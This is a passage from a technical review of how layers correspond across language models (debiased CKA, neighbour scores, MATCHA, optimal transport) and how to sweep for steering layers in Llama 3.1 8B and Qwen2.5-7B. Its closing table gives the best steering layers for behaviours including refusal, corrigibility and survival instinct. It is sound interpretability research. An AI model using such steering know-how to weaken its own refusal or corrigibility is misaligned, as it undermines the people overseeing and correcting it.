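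For noise like this, the score is close to $d/(d+n)$, where $d$ is the width and $n$ is the number of texts. At the width of Qwen2.5-7B, the score is 0.95 with 200 texts and 0.64 with 2,048, and it would take about 68,000 texts to lower it to 0.05. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so the inflation is smaller, but the raw score does not show how much smaller.

The remedy is debiased CKA. It sets the diagonals of both tables to zero, giving $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and replaces the sum in the numerator with

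$$H(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1\;\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and $K$ and $L$ come from the activations before centring. The score is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. In Tang and colleagues' test it was 0.001. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, likewise found that it detected no similarity between random matrices, even when one was up to 250,000 columns wide and had only 1,024 rows.

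A second control works for any score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the texts in one model, so that a given row no longer refers to the same text in both, and recompute the score. They repeat this 200 times and take roughly the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

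A CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 thus becomes 0.25.

Gröger and colleagues used this calibration to check a well-known claim that language models and vision models grow more alike as they improve. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. The correlation for mutual k-nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but did not match them more closely on the distances between items. This is a reason to prefer the neighbour score, though two language models reading the same text have more in common than a language model and a vision model.

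### Dominant dimensions

A few dimensions with very large values can determine either score. In the four-review example, the second model's extra number for review length lowers the CKA between the layers to 0.003, even though the second model's layer contains everything in the first's.

CKA can also err in the other direction, giving a high score to layers that have little in common. Suppose two layers have 100 dimensions each. In both, the first dimension tracks text length and has a variance of 100, and these two dimensions correlate at 0.95. The other 99 dimensions have a variance of 1 and are unrelated between the layers. Even with unlimited texts, CKA is 0.89. Debiasing doesn't help, because the similarity is real, though it is limited to text length.

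Removing the direction with the most variance from each layer and recomputing the score exposes this. The score falls to 0 in the 100-dimension example and rises to 1 in the review example. If a score for real layers changes a lot after one or two directions are removed, it mostly describes those directions, and it makes sense to find out what they correlate with before relying on the match.

### The diagonal in 24 models

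*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that layers match by depth. It compares 24 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using mutual k-nearest neighbours with $k = 10$ on 2,048 web texts.

The first example is a single text about ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B shared 7 of the text's 10 nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared 6 of 10, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. So the text's neighbours changed with depth in Llama, and they changed in a similar way in Gemma.

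To see whether this holds in general, Wolfram and Schein computed an affinity matrix for every pair of models. They defined a "generalized diagonal" and compared the average score inside it with the average outside. If the deeper model has $n$ layers and the other has $m$, layer $i$ of the first and layer $j$ of the second are on the diagonal when

$$j \le i \le j + n - m$$

The average was higher on the diagonal for every pair. An ordinary t-test assumes the entries are independent, but they aren't, because all the scores in a row share a layer and adjacent layers are similar. Wolfram and Schein therefore used a block bootstrap. They cut each matrix into overlapping 5 × 5 blocks, reassembled randomly chosen blocks 100,000 times, and counted how often the scrambled matrix had as large a difference as the real one. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.00484, or 0.0154 with 10 × 10 blocks.

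This is good evidence that depth matters, but weaker evidence that a layer's right match in another model lies at the same relative depth. The study doesn't test Qwen. Its models come from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

The opening example matches layers at different relative depths. Layer 10 is 31% of the way up Llama's 32 layers, while layer 20 is 48% of the way up Gemma's 42. Gemma's layer 13 is the closest in relative depth to Llama's layer 10. Layer 20 still counts as a match in the statistical test because the diagonal includes Gemma layers 10 to 20 for Llama layer 10.

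The diagonal widens as the difference in layer counts grows. For an 80-layer and a 32-layer model, it covers 49 of the 80 cells in each column, or 61% of the matrix. It leaves out only two corners, where early layers of one model are compared with late layers of the other. A significant result for such a pair shows only that those corners have lower scores. The test would be much more demanding for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where the diagonal covers only 5 of the 32 cells in each column.

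Wolfram and Schein also looked at the best match for each layer and found that it was never far from the same relative depth. Yet they describe a different pattern for Llama 3.1 70B and the 32-layer Mistral 7B. The early layers matched almost one to one, while the 70B model's middle layers corresponded to far fewer layers in Mistral. They say that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match one to one. If so, layer 15 of Mistral matches layer 15 or so of the larger model, whereas matching by relative depth would give layer 37 or 38. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest, though more weakly, that early layers match better by index. For the early layers of models with similar depth, matching by index and matching by relative depth differ by only a layer or two.

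The result also depends on the choice of text. Film reviews gave the same diagonal, but strings of random characters did not. With the random strings, the early and late layers of different models all resembled one another because they grouped strings that ended in the same few characters. The web texts may have had a similar problem, since in the opening example many of the neighbours that the two models shared ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Trimming stock endings from the texts would show how much of the agreement depends on them.

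The diagonal of the matrix was weak when one model processed English books and the other processed their German translations. Wolfram and Schein also compared Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-tuned version. The two matched at every depth on web text, but their late layers were much less alike on prompts that test instruction-following. For steering chat models, it is therefore better to build the matrix from chat prompts and use the instruction-tuned version of both models.

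### Scores between Qwen and Llama

The clearest overall scores come from Tang and colleagues, who tested whether similar representations can prove that one model is a copy of another. They compared seven independently trained models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-1.7B. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, debiased CKA ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so training made the models more alike, but much of the similarity was already there.

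Layers at different relative depths can also score high. In a second test, Tang and colleagues compared layer 18 across base and instruction-tuned versions of all seven models. That layer is about two-thirds of the way up Qwen2.5-7B but less than 40% of the way up Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models still averaged 0.646. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was slightly closer to Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). A score of 0.65 between a Qwen layer and a Llama layer is therefore ordinary and doesn't show that the layers match.

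*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024) measured how well 12 grammatical and lexical features explained the distances between sentences at each layer of 43 models, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. The features explained the most in the middle layers and little in the first and last. The peak came at a similar relative depth across model sizes within a family, but at different depths in different families.

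This counts against using relative depth to match Qwen layers to Llama layers, at least for grammar. The sentences were artificial and built around relative clauses, so other properties may peak at other depths. The finding that families are consistent covers only models with up to 14 billion parameters. That excludes Qwen3-32B, which Csordás and colleagues found to differ sharply from smaller models in its family.

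Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, fitted linear maps between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct at a quarter, half and three-quarters of their depth. They then passed the mapped activations through the target model's output matrix and measured accuracy on exam questions. Accuracy was 0% at all three depths. From the last layer, it was 70% going from Qwen to Llama and 58% in the other direction. The 0% scores are only weak evidence against matching layers by depth, because this test has the same weakness as the logit lens at early layers.

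### Similar representations with different reasoning

Usama and Chang make the best-known case that similarity between models can be misleading. Their main results average plain CKA over all 91 pairs of 14 models, including Llama 3.2 3B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They sorted 800 problems by how many of the models solved them. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. If models become alike by learning the same truths, CKA should instead be highest on the problems they get right.

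The gap was absent in the early layers and largest near the top. It also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and was wider in four base models. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They argue that on other hard problems, attention spreads out over the text, which blurs the differences between models.

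They also compared pairs of models using CKA, which was 0.906 on problems where the two models gave the same answer and 0.951 on problems where they gave different ones. From this and their other results, they conclude that models share a way of encoding the input but not a way of reasoning about it.

That may well be true, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. Plain CKA depends on the number of problems, which varied in the comparison of answers. CKA rose to 0.912 on the five problems that all 14 models solved, as a biased score would with so few examples. Group size can't explain the main gap, because the hard and easy groups were similar in size (201 and 224 problems). A neighbour score also showed the gap, at 0.645 against 0.584. However, the paper gives the same two values for both $k = 5$ and $k = 10$, which is an unlikely coincidence.

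The late layers are even harder to interpret. Usama and Chang report an average CKA of 0.274 for these layers but 0.917 for "deep layers" in another test, and they don't explain the difference.

Their finding that untrained models are more alike than trained ones also conflicts with Tang and colleagues' result. Bias in plain CKA could explain part of this, since pure noise would score 0.82 with 800 problems at the width of Qwen2.5-7B. But it can't explain why the untrained models also had a higher neighbour score, 0.592 compared with 0.435. Perhaps untrained layers group prompts by their final characters, as the early and late layers did with random strings. Running both studies' models on the same texts with debiased CKA would help resolve the conflict.

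Finally, all these activations come from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. A model that works through a problem step by step does most of its reasoning after that point. The study shows that similar activations on a question don't guarantee similar answers, but it provides much less evidence about whether the reasoning differs.

### Neighbouring layers that look alike

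Each layer changes the residual stream only a little, so adjacent layers in one model usually have similar geometry. *StructLens* (2026) describes "islands" of similar neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) used CKA to find blocks of similar layers in 13 models, including Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama, and found fairly high scores even between early and late layers. If a Llama layer resembles one layer in such a block, it will resemble the rest of the block almost as much. The highest score in a row of the affinity matrix may then exceed the next highest by too little to be meaningful.

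The right control is to match the layers at random and measure how much worse the result is. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, did this for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Their method matches all the layers at once and requires every layer to have an equal share of the match. It then reconstructs each layer's activations from those of the other model and measures how well the reconstructions correlate with the real activations. For the control, they shuffled the layer pairs but kept the best matching of individual dimensions within each pair.

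| Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 | Fitted layer matching | Random layer matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 |
| 0.5B | 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| 3B | 1B | 0.432 | 0.411 |
| 3B | 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 |

The fitted matchings ran along the diagonal, from early layers to early layers and late to late. But knowing the right layers improved the correlation by only 0.009 to 0.022. When Shah and Khosla instead chose the best partner for each layer separately, the clear order disappeared. It was also missing when they compared tables of distances between texts or predicted one layer from another with linear regression. So there is a preference for similar depths between Qwen and Llama, but by these measures it is slight. It shows up clearly only when the method has to use every layer equally. (Their main score also depends on matching individual dimensions, which may hide similarity between rotated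 spaces.)

Searching for the best match adds a further bias. The highest of 896 scores will be high even if the models have nothing in common, and deeper models offer more pairs to search. Calibrating each pair separately isn't enough to correct for this. Gröger and colleagues instead apply the same shuffle of the texts to every layer of one model and record the highest score in the whole shuffled matrix. The real maximum has to exceed the maxima from these shuffles.

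Passing that test shows that some pair of layers is similar, but the highest-scoring pair may still be the wrong match. A simple check is to split the texts into random halves several times and find the best match on each half. If layer 16 of Llama pairs with layer 14 of Qwen on one half and with layer 18 on the other, the matrix narrows the match to about five Qwen layers, and choosing among them requires another kind of evidence.

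## Building a layer map between two models

A layer map assigns each layer of a target model a corresponding layer, or blend of layers, in a source model. An affinity matrix scores every pair of layers without choosing among them. We can write the layer map as a matrix $\alpha$ with one row per target layer and one column per source layer. A one-to-one map has a single 1 in each row, while a many-to-many map divides each row's weight among several source layers.

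Moving an activation between models requires a feature map as well as a layer map. The feature map converts a vector from one model's coordinates into the other's. The effects of the two maps are easy to confuse, because a good feature map can make a mediocre layer map look better.

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) tests five kinds of layer map on the same models. Most of the comparisons below come from its experiments.

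### Counting by relative depth or from the last layer

The simplest map needs only the layer counts. If the source has $L_s$ layers and the target has $L_t$, target layer $\ell$ corresponds to source layer

$$s(\ell) = \left\lfloor \frac{L_s}{L_t}\,\ell \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Take Llama 3.1 8B as the target, with 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-7B as the source, with 28. For Llama layer 14, the formula gives 28/32 × 14 = 12.25, so the match is Qwen layer 12. Qwen has too few layers to go round, so its layers 0, 7, 14 and 21 each serve two Llama layers.

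When the target is the deeper model, rounding down matches the source's last layer to one slightly before the target's last layer. Counting from 0, the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B is 27, and its match in Llama is 32/28 × 27 = 30.9, which rounds down to 30 instead of the last layer, 31. The last layer of Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) matches layer 33 of Qwen2.5-3B (36 layers), two short of the end. Raj's formula avoids this by dividing by the index of the last layer.

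The second rule pairs the two last layers and counts backwards:

$$s(\ell) = \ell - (L_t - L_s)$$

Layers can also be matched by counting back from the last one. Llama has four more layers than Qwen, so Llama layer 14 corresponds to Qwen layer 10, and Llama's first four layers have no match. The argument for this rule is that each model has to end with a state that its output matrix can decode, so the last few layers of both probably do similar work.

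The argument is much weaker for the lower layers. Between Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-3B, the rule pairs Llama's first layer with Qwen's layer 20, which is past the middle of the model. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the two rules give the same pairs at the top and differ by up to three layers near the bottom.

One could also count from the first layer, since Wolfram and Schein found that early layers tend to match one to one. This rule matches Llama layer 14 to Qwen layer 14, while the other two reasonable rules match it to Qwen layer 10 or 12.

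### Turning CKA scores into weights

The counting rules ignore what the layers contain. A simple way to use the activations is to take the CKA scores in the affinity matrix and apply a softmax to each row to turn them into weights:

$$\alpha_{\ell j} = \frac{\exp(A_{\ell j}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(A_{\ell k}/T)}$$

Here $A_{\ell j}$ is the CKA between target layer $\ell$ and source layer $j$. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest score.

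The temperature matters a lot because CKA never exceeds 1. Suppose one Qwen layer scores 0.9 against a Llama layer and the other 27 score 0.5. With $T = 1$, the best layer gets a weight of 0.052, compared with 0.036 under an equal split. Even if it scored 1 and the others scored 0, its weight would be only 0.091, so the map would average over almost the whole model. With $T = 0.05$, the layer that scored 0.9 gets a weight of 0.99.

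Sudakov and colleagues found that a CKA map performed poorly, but they did not tune its temperature. If they left the temperature at 1, the weights were nearly equal, so the result is weak evidence against choosing layers by CKA.

### Mutual information in ExpertSteer

Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *ExpertSteer*, pair layers for a different purpose. They want to improve a general model by adding steering vectors from a specialist "expert" model, such as one trained on medical text. They first train an encoder for each expert layer that converts its activations to the target's width. They then use 500 examples to estimate the mutual information between every expert layer and every target layer:

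$$I(X;Y) = \iint p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\,dx\,dy$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one layer's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's, and it is 0 when the two are independent. It stays the same under any reversible change of coordinates, so it reflects shared information more than similar geometry.

Wang and colleagues select the pairs with the *lowest* mutual information. They reason that the target is most likely to lack the expert's knowledge there, so it has the most to gain. This is the opposite of matching layers. Low mutual information could also mean that the two layers do unrelated jobs, as an early and a late layer might.

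The method improved scores across families. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average maths score rose from 51.4 to 54.9 with a maths version of Qwen2.5-7B as the expert. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's medical score rose from 49.7 to 54.0 with a Llama-based medical expert. These gains come from the whole method, which also tunes the number of layer pairs and the steering strength on a development set.

Steering Qwen with a Llama-based finance expert raised its average score on financial tests from 65.5 to 70.9, even though the expert itself averaged 60.0. This fits poorly with the idea that steering fills gaps in Qwen's knowledge.

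A layer map could instead match each target layer to the source layer with which it has the highest mutual information. This would need far more than 500 examples, because mutual information is hard to estimate between vectors with thousands of dimensions.

### Hierarchical optimal transport

Shah and Khosla match all the layers at once, so that none is overused or left out. Their method is called hierarchical optimal transport. Optimal transport is the problem of moving goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest total cost.

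The method solves it at two levels. For each pair of layers, it first finds the cheapest way to match their individual dimensions, where matching two dimensions costs less the more they correlate across texts. The total is the cost $C_{ij}$ of pairing layer $i$ of the first model with layer $j$ of the second. It then finds the layer map $P$ with the lowest overall cost:

$$\min_P \sum_{ij} C_{ij}P_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{L},\quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{M},\quad P_{ij}\ge 0$$

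where $L$ and $M$ are the two layer counts. The constraints give every layer of a model an equal share of the match.

For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it helps to divide the total into 224 units. Each of Qwen's 28 layers supplies 8 units and each of Llama's 32 layers receives 7, so every Qwen layer must split its supply among Llama layers. If the optimal plan follows the diagonal, Llama layer 14 receives 6 units from Qwen layer 12 and 1 unit from layer 13.

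Shah and Khosla interpret such splits as a sign that a deeper model uses several layers to do what a shallower one does in a single layer. But here the split follows from the layer counts alone. When two models have the same number of layers, as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 3B do, the best plan is one-to-one, also because of their layer counts. The diagonal pattern is more informative because the method doesn't use the order of the layers.

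Matching individual dimensions can miss similarity between rotated spaces, so Shah and Khosla also offer a version that fits a rotation for each pair of layers, alternating between improving the rotation and improving the match. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B require 896 rotations.

### How MATCHA learns a map

Sudakov and colleagues propose MATCHA, a map that learns its weights from data and recalculates them for every prompt. Its input is a matrix $X^s$ of the source model's activations at the last token of the prompt, with one row per layer. They first rescale each layer by its own mean and standard deviation so that layers with large activations don't dominate.

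Every target layer has a query, a list of $d$ learned numbers that stays the same for all prompts. Every source layer gets a key, also of length $d$, which is its activation multiplied by a learned matrix $W^K$. The keys therefore change with the prompt. The score between a target layer and a source layer is the dot product of the query and the key, and a softmax turns each target layer's scores into weights:

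$$\alpha(X^s) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(X^sW^K)^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where $Q$ holds the queries. Suppose three source layers have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 for some target layer. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If another prompt gives scores of 1, 2 and 0, the first two weights trade places.

MATCHA uses these weights to blend the source activations, one blend per target layer. It then converts each blend to the target's width with a learned projection $W$ and adds a correction from a small feed-forward network:

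$$Z = \alpha(X^s)\,X^s\,W, \qquad \hat X^t = Z + \mathrm{FF}(Z)$$

All layers share the same $W$ and correction network. This makes the layer map easier to interpret, because the feature map can't compensate for a bad match at one layer with a different projection.

Training adjusts the queries, $W^K$, $W$ and the correction network to minimise the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared difference between $\hat X^t$ and the activations $X^t$ that the target model produces on the same prompt. After training, MATCHA needs only the source model's activations.

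### Results for 42 pairs of models

Sudakov and colleagues used seven instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B, and Google's Gemma 2 2B. They trained a separate map for each of the 42 ordered pairs. They used 1,030 prompts for training and tuning and 300 for testing, all from LIMA, a small, varied set of instructions.

Their main score is Recall@1. For each test prompt, they take the reconstructed activation and find the nearest real activation of the target model. The score is the share of prompts for which that nearest activation belongs to the same prompt. Random guessing among 300 prompts would score about 0.003.

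They also tested whether probes transfer. They trained probes on the target model to predict whether its answers to trivia questions were correct, chose the best layer, and applied that layer's probe to activations mapped from the source.

| Map | Recall@1, equal depth | Recall@1, deeper source | Recall@1, shallower source | Probe AUROC, equal depth | Probe AUROC, deeper source | Probe AUROC, shallower source |
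|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer backwards | 0.716 | 0.759 | n/a | 0.647 | 0.634 | n/a |
| Relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Relative depth, separate regressions | 0.541 | 0.617 | 0.627 | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| CKA with a softmax | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 | 0.549 | 0.593 | 0.597 |
| Hierarchical optimal transport | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.652 |
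| MATCHA | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

Sudakov and colleagues label the last two groups "bigger to smaller" and "smaller to bigger" based on the number of layers. Going from Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen2.5-7B counts as "bigger to smaller" because the 3B model has more layers.

MATCHA beat relative depth by 0.09 to 0.12 on Recall@1, and the gains were largest between models of different families. Its advantage in probe transfer was much smaller, at 0.037, 0.004 and 0.029. The 0.004 gain is within the variation between training runs.

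Small differences in Recall@1 also deserve little weight. When two models have the same number of layers, the relative-depth and last-layer rules give exactly the same map, yet they scored 0.727 and 0.716. The gap is even smaller when the source is deeper (0.757 and 0.759), so the two rules are indistinguishable on Recall@1 in that case.

The feature map also affects Recall@1. The third row uses the same relative-depth rule as the second but fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers, as the earlier method Command-V does. This lowered Recall@1 by 0.186, 0.140 and 0.059 in the three groups. In two of them, the drop was larger than MATCHA's gain over relative depth. A likely reason is that each regression must fit thousands of dimensions from about 1,000 prompts, while a shared projection learns from every layer at once.

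With optimal transport, reconstructions matched the right prompt only 3% to 4% of the time (recall@1), but probes transferred almost as well as they did with relative depth. A probe reads a single direction, so it can work even when the rest of the reconstruction is poor. Recall@1 therefore does not reliably predict whether a probe will transfer.

The simpler versions of MATCHA may be enough for probes. Among the methods and variants that Sudakov and colleagues compared, MATCHA without its correction network had the best probe score on 11 of the 42 pairs, and the full version had the best on 9. From Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen2.5-7B, the version without the network scored 0.708, and relative depth scored 0.607.

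Part of that gap came from the choice of probe layer. When Sudakov and colleagues instead chose the Qwen layer whose probe worked best on mapped activations from a validation set, the score for relative depth rose to 0.654 and the score for the simplified MATCHA rose to 0.720. Anyone with some labelled examples for the source model can choose the layer this way.

### Bands of source layers

In MATCHA's learned maps, most of the weight lay near the relative-depth line, but each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. When two models had different numbers of layers, the middle of the band bulged away from the line. Maps involving Gemma were less orderly.

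Sudakov and colleagues conclude that the correspondence between layers is inherently many-to-many. To test this, they kept only the $k$ largest weights for each target layer. Every retrieval score fell, and keeping one source layer did much worse than keeping several. This isn't a fair test of one-to-one maps, because the feature map was trained on blends of layers but tested on single ones.

The bands may have a simpler explanation, which is that neighbouring layers hold nearly the same state. Suppose a Llama layer draws on Qwen layers 11, 12 and 13 with weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Writing $c$ for each layer's contribution and ignoring the rescaling, the blend is

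$$0.25\,x_{11} + 0.5\,x_{12} + 0.25\,x_{13} = x_{11} + 0.75\,c_{12} + 0.25\,c_{13}$$

The blend includes the full state after layer 11, and the weights affect only the two small additions. Many other sets of weights would produce almost the same blend, so the training loss differs little between them.

A blend can also represent a position between two layers. By relative depth, Llama layer 14 matches position 12.25 in Qwen. A one-to-one map has to round that, but a blend can put a weight of 0.75 on layer 12 and 0.25 on layer 13. We would therefore expect a narrow band even if the two models did the same work at exactly the same relative depths.

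Shah and Khosla's controls support this explanation. Matching the layers at random barely lowered their scores. Keeping only the top-weighted layer in each row lowered them more than random matching did in three of the four Qwen–Llama pairs. For Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation was 0.345 with single layers and 0.411 with blends assigned at random. Blending helps reconstruction even when the layers are mismatched, so better reconstruction is weak evidence that what one Llama layer does is spread over several Qwen layers.

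A good control would be to train MATCHA between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, where each layer's correct match is almost certainly the layer with the same index. The width of the band in that case would show how much of the band comes from neighbouring layers being similar.

A large weight shows that a source layer's state helps predict the target's state on the same prompt, but it doesn't show that the source layer plays the same causal role. Sudakov and colleagues found that steering transferred better through MATCHA than through the other maps, but their experiment tested the layer map and feature map together rather than the individual weights.

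### Does the map depend on the prompt?

Sudakov and colleagues also suggest that the correspondence between layers changes with the input. Their main evidence is that MATCHA did better than versions with a fixed map. One of these versions, which learned a single weight matrix for all prompts, averaged a Recall@1 of 0.707 over the 42 pairs, compared with about 0.83 for MATCHA.

But relative depth is also a fixed map, and it averaged about 0.72. The learned matrix could have closely approximated relative depth and scored about the same. It did slightly worse, which suggests a problem with training rather than a limit of fixed maps.

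In another variant, Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA as usual, averaged its weights over held-out prompts, and used that average for every test prompt. This fixed map had the lowest reconstruction error on 21 of the 42 pairs, while the full MATCHA had the lowest on 15. On Recall@1, however, the full version won on 25 pairs and the fixed map on 10.

The averaged map was less reliable. From Qwen2.5-7B to Llama 3.1 8B, its Recall@1 was 0.852, with little variation between runs, well above the 0.753 for relative depth. In the other direction, it averaged 0.747, below the 0.814 for relative depth. The standard deviation over three training runs was 0.309, so at least one run must have scored far below the average. Some trained maps clearly rely on adjusting their weights to the prompt. But for many pairs, a single map for all prompts works about as well, so there is little evidence that the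 layers themselves match differently from prompt to prompt.

### Choosing a map

Relative depth is the best starting point for most purposes. It needs no extra computation, and it had the best Recall@1 of the simple maps or tied for the best. The layer it picks is best treated as the middle of a range. For Llama 3.1 8B layer 14, the range to test is Qwen2.5-7B layers 10 to 14, which covers all three counting rules. For layers near the output, counting from the last layer is safer than using relative depth rounded down.

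If the counting rules disagree by more than a few layers, the next step is to compute an affinity matrix with debiased CKA or nearest neighbours. A softmax over its scores needs a low temperature and a check that the weights aren't nearly equal. Optimal transport is suited to comparing two whole models, because it uses every layer and gives one overall score. ExpertSteer's rule is useful for deciding where a specialist model might add something, but not for finding matching layers.

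MATCHA makes the most sense for reusing a probe on a new model when there is no labelled data to train one. It needs about 1,000 unlabelled prompts and the activations of every source layer, and it has to be trained separately for each pair of models. With enough labelled examples, training a new probe on the new model is simpler.

MATCHA's tests covered models with 16 to 36 layers, but none from Qwen3 or Qwen3.5. Csordás and colleagues found that information from earlier tokens arrives unusually late in Qwen3-32B, so a map trained on Qwen2.5 is no guide to that model.

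For steering, even a good map only narrows the search for the best layer. The map's weights are based on how well activations can be reconstructed, so the layer where a vector has the most effect may be elsewhere in the mapped range or outside it. Finding that layer requires a layer sweep in the model that will receive the vector.

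## Choosing the steering layer in each family by a sweep

In a layer sweep, a researcher adds a steering vector at one layer, records how much the model's behaviour changes, and repeats this at the other layers. In published sweeps, the best layer for steering Qwen2.5-7B is much later than the layer at the same relative depth as Llama 3.1 8B's best layer, but the larger Qwen2.5 models don't clearly follow this pattern.

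### How to run the sweep

The vector should come from the layer where it will be added. The mean difference at layer 10 contains only the information about the trait that the model has computed by that point. Adding it at layer 20 would change both where the vector is added and how well its direction fits. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, compared the vectors from neighbouring layers in 14 models and found that the direction changes quickly at first and then settles. Reusing one layer's vector everywhere would therefore bias the sweep towards nearby layers. Extracting a new vector at every layer takes almost no extra compute, because one run of the contrasting examples gives the activations at all of them.

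The examples need to be split into three sets: one to compute the vectors, one to choose the layer and one to measure the final effect. Raj, for instance, used 900 questions about sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks) for the vectors, 300 to choose the layer and 300 for the final test. Without the last set, the reported effect would be too high, because the best of 28 layers on any one set of questions is partly the best by luck. Luck made little difference in Raj's study, where steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the questions used to choose the layer and 0.124 on the held-out ones.

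Each of Raj's questions has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. The score $B$ is the average probability of that answer, counting only the two options. The sweep has two stages:

1. Add the vector at every layer, once with strength +1 and once with −1, and find the layer where the two scores differ most.
2. Take that layer and the four on either side of it, and try eight strengths from −2 to 2 at each.

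With $B_0$ as the score without steering, the chosen layer is the one with the largest total movement in both directions:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell\left[\max_{\alpha>0}\big(B(\alpha,\ell)-B_0\big)+\max_{\alpha<0}\big(B_0-B(\alpha,\ell)\big)\right]$$

Suppose the unsteered score is 0.50. Steering at one layer can raise it to 0.62 or lower it to 0.45, a total of 0.17. Steering at another can raise it to 0.58 or lower it to 0.38, a total of 0.20. The formula picks the second layer, even though steering at the first increases the behaviour more. Someone who wants to steer in only one direction should select the layer by its effect in that direction.

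For Llama 3.1 8B, the two stages take 118 steered runs of the validation questions, compared with 256 for trying all eight strengths at all 32 layers. However, a layer that responds only to stronger vectors can do badly in the coarse scan and fall outside the nine-layer window. If the best layer is at the edge of the window, the window should move.

The same strength setting can also push harder at one layer than at another, relative to the residual stream. Raj ran a separate test at seven depths, keeping the relative strength fixed, and measured how much steering one behaviour shifted the others. The average shift was 0.036 at a relative depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. So depth matters even when the relative strength is equal. But the average covers four models, and three of them had their best steering layers near 0.42.

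A comparison between Qwen and Llama should also add the vector at the same token positions in both. Raj adds it from the start of the answer, while Xu adds it at every token, including prompt tokens. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) suggests that positions matter. It measured how a prompt that asks for sycophancy changes the activations at layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. Adding the same vector at every token is a different intervention from prompting, so the best layer for it may not be the one where a prompt has the most effect.

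The measure used to choose the layer should match the intended use. After selecting layers on two-choice questions, Raj had the steered models write free answers, which another model scored from 0 to 4. Steering changed sycophancy as intended, with average scores of 1.35 for negative steering, 2.29 for no steering and 2.77 for positive steering. But steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Another layer might have controlled hallucination in free text, but a sweep over two-choice questions can't test that. A reasonable compromise is to run the coarse scan on two-choice questions, which need no generated text, and then compare the few remaining candidate layers on written answers.

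### Best layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B

Raj's sweep covered seven behaviours in the instruction-tuned versions of both models. The third column below shows the Qwen layer that matches each Llama layer by relative depth, for comparison with the Qwen layer selected in the sweep.

| Behaviour | Best layer in Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B layer by relative depth | Best layer in Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
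| Sycophancy | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Refusal | 13 | 11 | 18 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 11 | 18 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) | 14 | 12 | 18 |
| Survival instinct | 13 | 11 | 19 |
| Myopic reward (preferring immediate rewards) | 12 | 10 | 18 |
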